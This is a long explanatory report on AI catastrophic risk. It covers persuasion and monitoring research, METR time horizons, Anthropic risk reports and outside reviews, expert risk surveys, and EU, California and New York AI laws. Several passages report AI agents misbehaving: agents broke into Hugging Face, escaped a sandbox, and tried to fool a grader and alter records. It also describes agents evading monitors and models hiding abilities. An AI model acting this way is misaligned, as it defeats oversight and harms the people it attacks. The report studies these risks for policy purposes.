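One of RAND's four requirements for human extinction is the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping. Researchers test persuasion by measuring what people believe or do after talking to an AI system and comparing the results with those of a skilled human persuader.

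Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because the donations were real money, they are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, which people can easily change without changing what they do.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a much smaller effect when the persuasion was hidden. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

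The results are compatible, because a chatbot that argues openly can answer every objection, while one that has to wait for the subject to come up gets few chances to make its case. Secretly shifting opinion across a whole country therefore looks difficult, though a one-point shift could still decide a close referendum. But an attacker who wanted a password from an engineer at a power station would have to persuade only one person, and could argue openly while posing as a colleague. Neither experiment tested whether AI could talk people into doing something dangerous or illegal.

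Concealment needs different tests. AISI's RealityTest benchmark measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in speech and text and in five languages. Other tests measure whether an agent can do something forbidden without a monitor catching it. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's warning that such monitoring is getting harder is based on tests since May, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found some of the changes happening faster than they had expected.

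The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped notice for days, but investigators later reconstructed the attack from messages the agents had left. RAND's extreme-warming scenario would require hiding factories from international monitors for ten years, which is much harder than hiding for a few days from people who aren't looking.

### Long autonomous work

Catastrophic plans would probably involve months or years of work. METR measures progress towards this with the 50% time horizon. If an AI system has a horizon of eight hours, it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them much faster. METR's original study, in 2025, found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The more recent trend is faster, with a doubling about every four months:

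horizon after *m* months = horizon now × 2^(*m* ÷ 4)

At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. It finds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The time horizon is easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

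Everyday work is also messier than a test. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with the benchmarks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from real work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead. These could narrow the gap, but to close it they would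 have to explain a 133-fold difference.

The 80% standard matters for a long plan. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step will complete a ten-step plan without a mistake only 11% of the time. It will do much better if it can try again after every failure, but an agent that has to stay hidden may not get another try, because one failure could expose it.

Judgement is another weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for programming and mathematics but less well where answers are hard to check quickly.

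OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents at the level of a "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. An AI system acting against those people would have to do both itself.

### Survival without human maintenance

Today's AI falls furthest short in its ability to keep running after people have gone. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, about 770 for each of those robots. Most factory robots stay in one place and repeat a few movements.

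Humanoid robots are more flexible, but their jobs are still narrow. One of the best-documented trials took place at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where robots from the company Figure spent much of 2025 loading sheet-metal parts for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped build 30,000 cars. Figure said the forearm broke down more often than any other part. Repeating one job thousands of times is much easier than finding a leak in a flooded basement or repairing a power line after a storm. Forecasts of explosive industrial growth assume that robots will learn to do that kind of work.

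Without people to maintain them, computer chips would probably keep working for longer than their power supply. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips caused 148 of them. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a chip and nobody had replaced any, the cluster would have lost about 6% of its chips a year, and more than half would still have worked after ten years. Power stations need fuel and grids need repair crews, so most data centres would lose power within days or weeks, though a small site with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer.

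Making new chips would be harder still. The most advanced machines for printing circuits have about 100,000 parts, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. An AI system that killed everyone today would therefore soon destroy itself, unless it had first taken control and made people build robots that could do their work.

### How risk reports combine the evidence

Some developers publish risk reports, which combine capability evaluations with evidence about a system's behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the period up to 15 July and assesses four threat models.

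Its section on misalignment argues that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. The argument about hidden abilities is especially important because a model that could hide what it can do might also be able to hide bad behaviour or get around the safeguards.

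Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with the same name as the company's own report.

The report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report. Capability evaluations can show that a model needs such filters, but they would not have caught this failure, so someone also has to check that the filters are running.

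### How outsiders check the reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found its evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report itself as evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

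METR got much more access for its November review of the August report's section on automated research. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster research gives everyone less time to find and fix problems. If progress doubles in speed, AI will improve as much in the six months it takes to build a safeguard as it used to in a year.

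Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

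METR's own estimate was that by October Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff felt that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait weeks for the result.

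Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's staff didn't test the unreleased models, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster, which may well be true. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should demand the full version of the assessment.

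## Estimating how likely catastrophe is

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Most of the estimates they have are therefore opinions. Researchers ask people for their judgement through surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments, or they split a catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each one.

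### What surveys find

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. A second, randomly chosen group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording probably affected the answers.

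Individual estimates vary even more. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Elon Musk has put the odds of "annihilation" at 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could happen without everyone dying.

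### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the extra rounds help clear up misunderstandings.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by 34 to 163 people.

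For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

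The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made practical and cost-effective efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
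|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe AI into use | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%. Three of those are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy and straining resources.

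The figure for environmental harm looks surprisingly high given the IEA's projection that data centres will cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. This may be partly because a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina, for example, killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, but a disaster that caused the same damage, about $125 billion, would pass the financial threshold. The 21.5% in the table is therefore not the probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

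The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered for the study and only 20% of those the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed it. The experts specialised in AI risk, not forecasting, and about 79% came from Europe or North America.

The effect of mitigations is also hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined a new law and another a few voluntary tests. The highest risk estimates fell the most, but they also had the most room to drop.

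The experts agreed much less about which risks worried them most. When asked to choose three from the full list, 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, the second most common.

### The Lancet study and the forecasting tournament

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet published a study of 17 threats to health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission assigned "extinction potential" to two of the threats: malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine.

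For the probability of extinction, the commission relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. In these tournaments, people predict many events, and the organisers score the predictions once they know what happened. Superforecasters are people who have consistently predicted better than others. According to Anderson, the tournament's 89 superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%. Its AI specialists put it at 3%.

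These forecasts are older than the study's date suggests, because the tournament took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but it doesn't show that 0.4% is too low, because predicting progress in mathematics is very different from predicting human extinction, which no one could confirm afterwards.

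The commission compared its other threats by how many years of healthy life better policy could save between 2025 and 2100. The measure, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), counts years lost to illness, disability and early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the avoidable loss is the difference between plausible best and worst futures. Obesity ranked first, with 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs, about 46 times the toll of Covid-19.

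A rough calculation puts AI extinction on the same scale. If 8.2 billion people died and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total would be 328 billion DALYs. Multiplying by the two probabilities gives:

- **Superforecasters:** 328 billion × 0.4% = about 1.3 billion DALYs
- **AI specialists:** 328 billion × 3% = about 10 billion DALYs

On either figure, extinction caused by AI would pass the commission's one-billion-DALY threshold for a major threat, but obesity would still rank higher. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and including them could reverse the order.

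The commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the danger. The risk of extinction from AI is similarly hard to estimate, because the systems that could cause it may not exist yet either.

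The tournament and the Delphi study give very different near-term estimates, but they also use different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the Delphi threshold was one million. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, so the thresholds may not explain the whole gap.

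### Multiplying the steps in a chain

Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step that would have to happen and multiply the results, as in the waterworks example, instead of estimating the overall probability directly. They have to estimate each step assuming that the earlier ones have already happened.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how likely AI-assisted attacks on power grids are to kill more than a million people within ten years. All the percentages below are illustrative, including those for a possible world with weak defences and one with strong defences.

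| Step | Average | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, or a person using one, attacks a power grid | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The attack gains control of equipment | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| It spreads to many grids | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Engineers take more than a month to restore power | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| More than a million people die | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| **All five steps** | **0.5%** | **4.4%** | **0.0025%** |

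Multiplying the averages gives 0.5%, or one chance in 200. But this assumes that the steps are independent, and weak defences would make several of them more likely at once. If the analyst thinks the two worlds are equally likely, the correct answer is:

(4.4% + 0.0025%) ÷ 2 = about 2.2%

This is more than four times the first answer, even though the average for each step is unchanged. An attack that had already spread to many grids would be strong evidence that defences were weak. The analyst should then raise the chance of a month-long blackout from 25% to about 44%.

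One step can also make later steps less likely. If the first attack frightened governments into disconnecting their grids from outside networks, the attack might never spread. The number of steps also affects the estimate, because an analyst who is reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 99% can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

### Adding up separate routes

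The overall risk can be high even if the probability of each route is low, because the chance of at least one catastrophe grows with the number of routes. Ten independent routes at 2.2% each would give about a 20% chance. If the same weak defences made all ten routes easier, as in the example, the chance would be about 18%, because the catastrophes would be more likely to happen together, leaving more futures with none. If the ten routes were ten descriptions of the same event, the chance would be 2.2%.

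If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures this way because the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

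### What researchers could measure along the way

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical probability of extinction. Their October 2026 analysis looks instead for quantities that researchers could measure at the steps along the way. For the power-grid example, these might include:

- **Attack:** how often AI agents attack systems without permission, in tests and in real incidents
- **Control of equipment:** how far agents get in a realistic copy of a grid's control system
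- **Spread:** how many grids use the same software or supplier
- **Repair:** how quickly engineers restore power in drills, and how many spare transformers they have
- **Deaths:** how long hospitals' fuel and towns' clean water would last, and how many extra people died in past blackouts

Each of these measurements could show that an assumption in the table was badly wrong, though none gives the probability of a million deaths. They could also show whether the risk was rising. For instance, if half the world's grids moved to one supplier, an analyst would have good reason to raise the estimate for spread.

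Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, limit and stop them. In general terms:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

Neither side of the formula has an agreed unit, so it can't produce a safety score for AI as a whole. A narrower comparison could work if both sides used the same unit, such as time. In the Hugging Face incident, about ten days passed between an agent discovering the exposed login details and OpenAI realising that its agents were behind the break-in. Repeated drills could measure whether companies were getting faster at noticing attacks than agents were at carrying them out.

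A widening gap would not prove that catastrophe was near, because existing safeguards might still be adequate. But a constant gap could already be unsafe.

### Can governments use such uncertain numbers?

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the RAND team was "skeptical of the value of predictions like these for policymaking and risk reduction". A minister who learns that the chance of extinction is 3% still doesn't know whether to protect missile launchers, laboratories or power stations. RAND's list of what an AI system would need to cause extinction is more useful for that choice.

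Leaving out a probability estimate can mislead readers as much as giving one that seems more precise than it is. The Euronews headline *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) would fit a probability of 0.4% or 40%.

The main argument for making estimates is that governments can't avoid relying on them. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though the danger were negligible or impossible to reduce. Writing down a probability lets other people challenge it. Saeri and colleagues note that international risk-management standards advise organisations to rank risks by likelihood as well as impact.

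A rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is will often be enough to decide whether to fund a measure against it. Suppose a $1 billion monitoring programme would cut the chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people by a tenth, and a government is willing to spend up to $1 million to save a life. The programme is worth funding if the chance of the epidemic without it is above 1 in 1,000, so the government only needs to know whether the chance is above that level.

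| Chance of the epidemic without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | About $33,000 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $10 million |

The government should pay for the programme whether the chance is 3% or 0.4%, so it doesn't need to settle that disagreement first. It only needs to know whether the chance is above 0.1%, where the cost per life saved reaches $1 million. The most important question may then be whether the programme would really cut the risk by a tenth, and the Delphi study did not cover how well any particular measure would work.

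### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, warning that it could threaten humanity's existence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that such warnings are a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does, including through data centres and its use in war. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

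Lennard also says the warnings may be hype to attract investors, though she acknowledges that AI shares had fallen in the preceding days. Her main argument doesn't depend on what the executives believe, since even a sincere warning could take up time that lawmakers might have spent on polluted water or a bombed school.

One reply is that the same warnings can strengthen the case against the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. Someone who accepts that argument has reason to care about both present and future harms.

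The best evidence on public opinion also counts against the distraction argument. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about existential threat made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

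But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for months, and the experiments didn't measure what politicians or newspapers do. A parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year has fewer for one subject if it gives more to the other. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) describes AI as having raced to the front of the global conversation, but this is a journalist's impression and doesn't show that concern about the climate has fallen. A better test would compare hearings, budgets and new laws before and after prominent warnings about extinction to see whether work on data centres and military AI slowed down.

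## Rules for AI developers and agreements between states

New AI laws mostly require developers to plan, test and report, and leave them free to decide whether to release a model. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop companies from building the most powerful systems. Governments have also begun to discuss shared rules, because a model built in one country can cause harm in any other.

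### What each kind of rule would block

A rule prevents harm by blocking a step the harm depends on. Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent to hundreds of waterworks.

| Rule | How it could prevent harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Nobody builds a more dangerous successor to the agent | Everyone loses the successor's benefits, and some countries may ignore the limit |
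| Testing before release | The developer finds a dangerous skill or habit before any waterworks installs the agent | The agent may recognise the test |
| Limits on dangerous knowledge | An attacker asks the agent how to contaminate the supply and gets no help | Researchers with good reasons to ask get no help either |
| Outside audits | An auditor discovers that a safety filter isn't running | The developer may withhold evidence |
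| Incident reporting | One waterworks has a near miss, and the others fix the same fault | Somebody has to notice the near miss first |
| Liability | The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to add safeguards | No company can pay for damage larger than its assets |

Liability is a weak deterrent, especially against the largest disasters. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so its owners would have too little reason to prevent the rest. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will cover software, including AI. People will be able to claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for damage to nature that nobody owns.

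### What the laws require

The *EU AI Act* (2024) has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run power grids or select job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though its developer can argue that it is safe enough to be excluded, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

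Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The simplest way to comply is to sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though Meta refused to do so. The code's safety chapter focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market. CSET thinks the code goes far beyond what the industry was already doing.

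*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Employees who assess these risks can warn the authorities without losing their jobs.

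New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the definitions in California's law. It adds faster reporting and a dedicated state office, which the large developers have to pay for. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

| | EU (models with systemic risk) | California | New York |
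|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Harm threshold | One death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among others | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Deadline for reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
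| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3% of that revenue would be $600 million. California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million shortly before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

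Both states also dropped stricter requirements from their bills. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, a developer only has to explain how it uses outside assessors. New York's original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. The EU's AI Office has more power, since it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

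### Where environmental damage counts

The European Union defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of several harms, including "serious harm to property or the environment". If an AI system at a chemical plant opened the wrong valve and killed every fish in a river, that would probably qualify, even if no people were hurt.

California and New York usually would not require an AI developer to report an incident that ruined only a river. The damage would count only if it exceeded $1 billion in property, and wild fish in a public river may not be anyone's property. The AI system must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An escape that injures even one person, however, must be reported.

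Under EU rules, a serious incident has to involve an incident or malfunction, so emissions from a data centre that works normally don't count. The EU has postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI inside products such as machinery from August 2028.

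The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made these changes, also narrows what counts as a "safety component", one of the tests for whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only to improve efficiency. The supplier of an agent that cuts a waterworks' spending on chemicals could therefore argue that its product isn't a safety component, even though a mistake could poison people across a city.

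Developers of the most powerful models already have to report serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but the law firm Freshfields points out that it covers only high-risk systems, not this separate duty for developers of the most powerful models. Under the code of practice, these developers have 15 days to report serious environmental harm and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

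None of these laws covers slow damage well. The California and New York laws count only harm from a single incident, which excludes a shrinking reservoir or an economy that gradually uses up its farmland. War is also mostly excluded, because the EU act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes and the two state laws exempt lawful activity by the federal government.

The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. An incident that killed 51 people would be catastrophic under California's law but only "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic", on the scale Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of experts.

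### Would the laws have covered the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026, and none of these laws clearly covers the attack. The EU act generally doesn't apply to research done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

The attack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, so the best fit under California's rules is the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The agents did try to fool a grader and alter records during a test, but that test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could therefore argue either side of whether the attack falls into this category.

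Even under a clear duty to report, OpenAI's report would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible. The reporting periods in California and New York start only once the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline would therefore have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July.

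A law that required a report whenever an agent got out of its sandbox could have worked better, because one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack. It would also produce many reports of harmless escapes, and officials would need enough staff to work out which ones mattered.

The reports are confidential. California will publish only anonymous yearly summaries from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Confidentiality protects security details, but another developer may not learn enough from a summary to fix the same fault. Aviation investigators, by contrast, publish detailed accounts of crashes. According to Global Issues, Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that incident reporting and independent scrutiny may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

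### Companies' own safety policies

Before these laws, companies wrote their own rules. In a typical safety policy, a company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic went further in its first policy, from 2023, promising not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them, even if its competitors carried on.

Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

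In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories also accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company, because if the most careful developer stops, the others may reach the same abilities a few months later with weaker safeguards. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, so none stops, much as the boards in the Production Web all speed up because the others have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

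California's law lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own policy. But the developer writes the policy and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore remove a commitment to pause without breaking the law. A fixed legal minimum would prevent this, and developers would no longer have to fear that rivals will do less.

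### Proposals to stop building superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories include Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel prize-winner Geoffrey Hinton. The statement sets no end date for the prohibition and does not specify how governments would decide that a system was close to superintelligence.

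The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A treaty drafted by its researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type common in AI data centres, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

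### Could inspectors check?

Training a powerful model takes many specialised chips, which gives inspectors something to count:

days of training = operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per day)

An H100 can do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day.

| Training run | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 30,000 | About 3 months |
| 10²⁴ operations | 80 | About 1 year |
| 10²⁴ operations | 16 | About 5 years |

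A site with 30,000 of these chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, so a grid operator or a satellite could probably spot it, but eighty chips would fit in an ordinary office building. A ban at the higher level would therefore be much easier to check than one at the lower level, which would depend on knowing where almost every chip was.

Tracking new chips is possible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a few factories use those machines. Finding the millions of chips that companies already own would be harder. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find on site, and rewards for whistleblowers could help expose hidden data centres.

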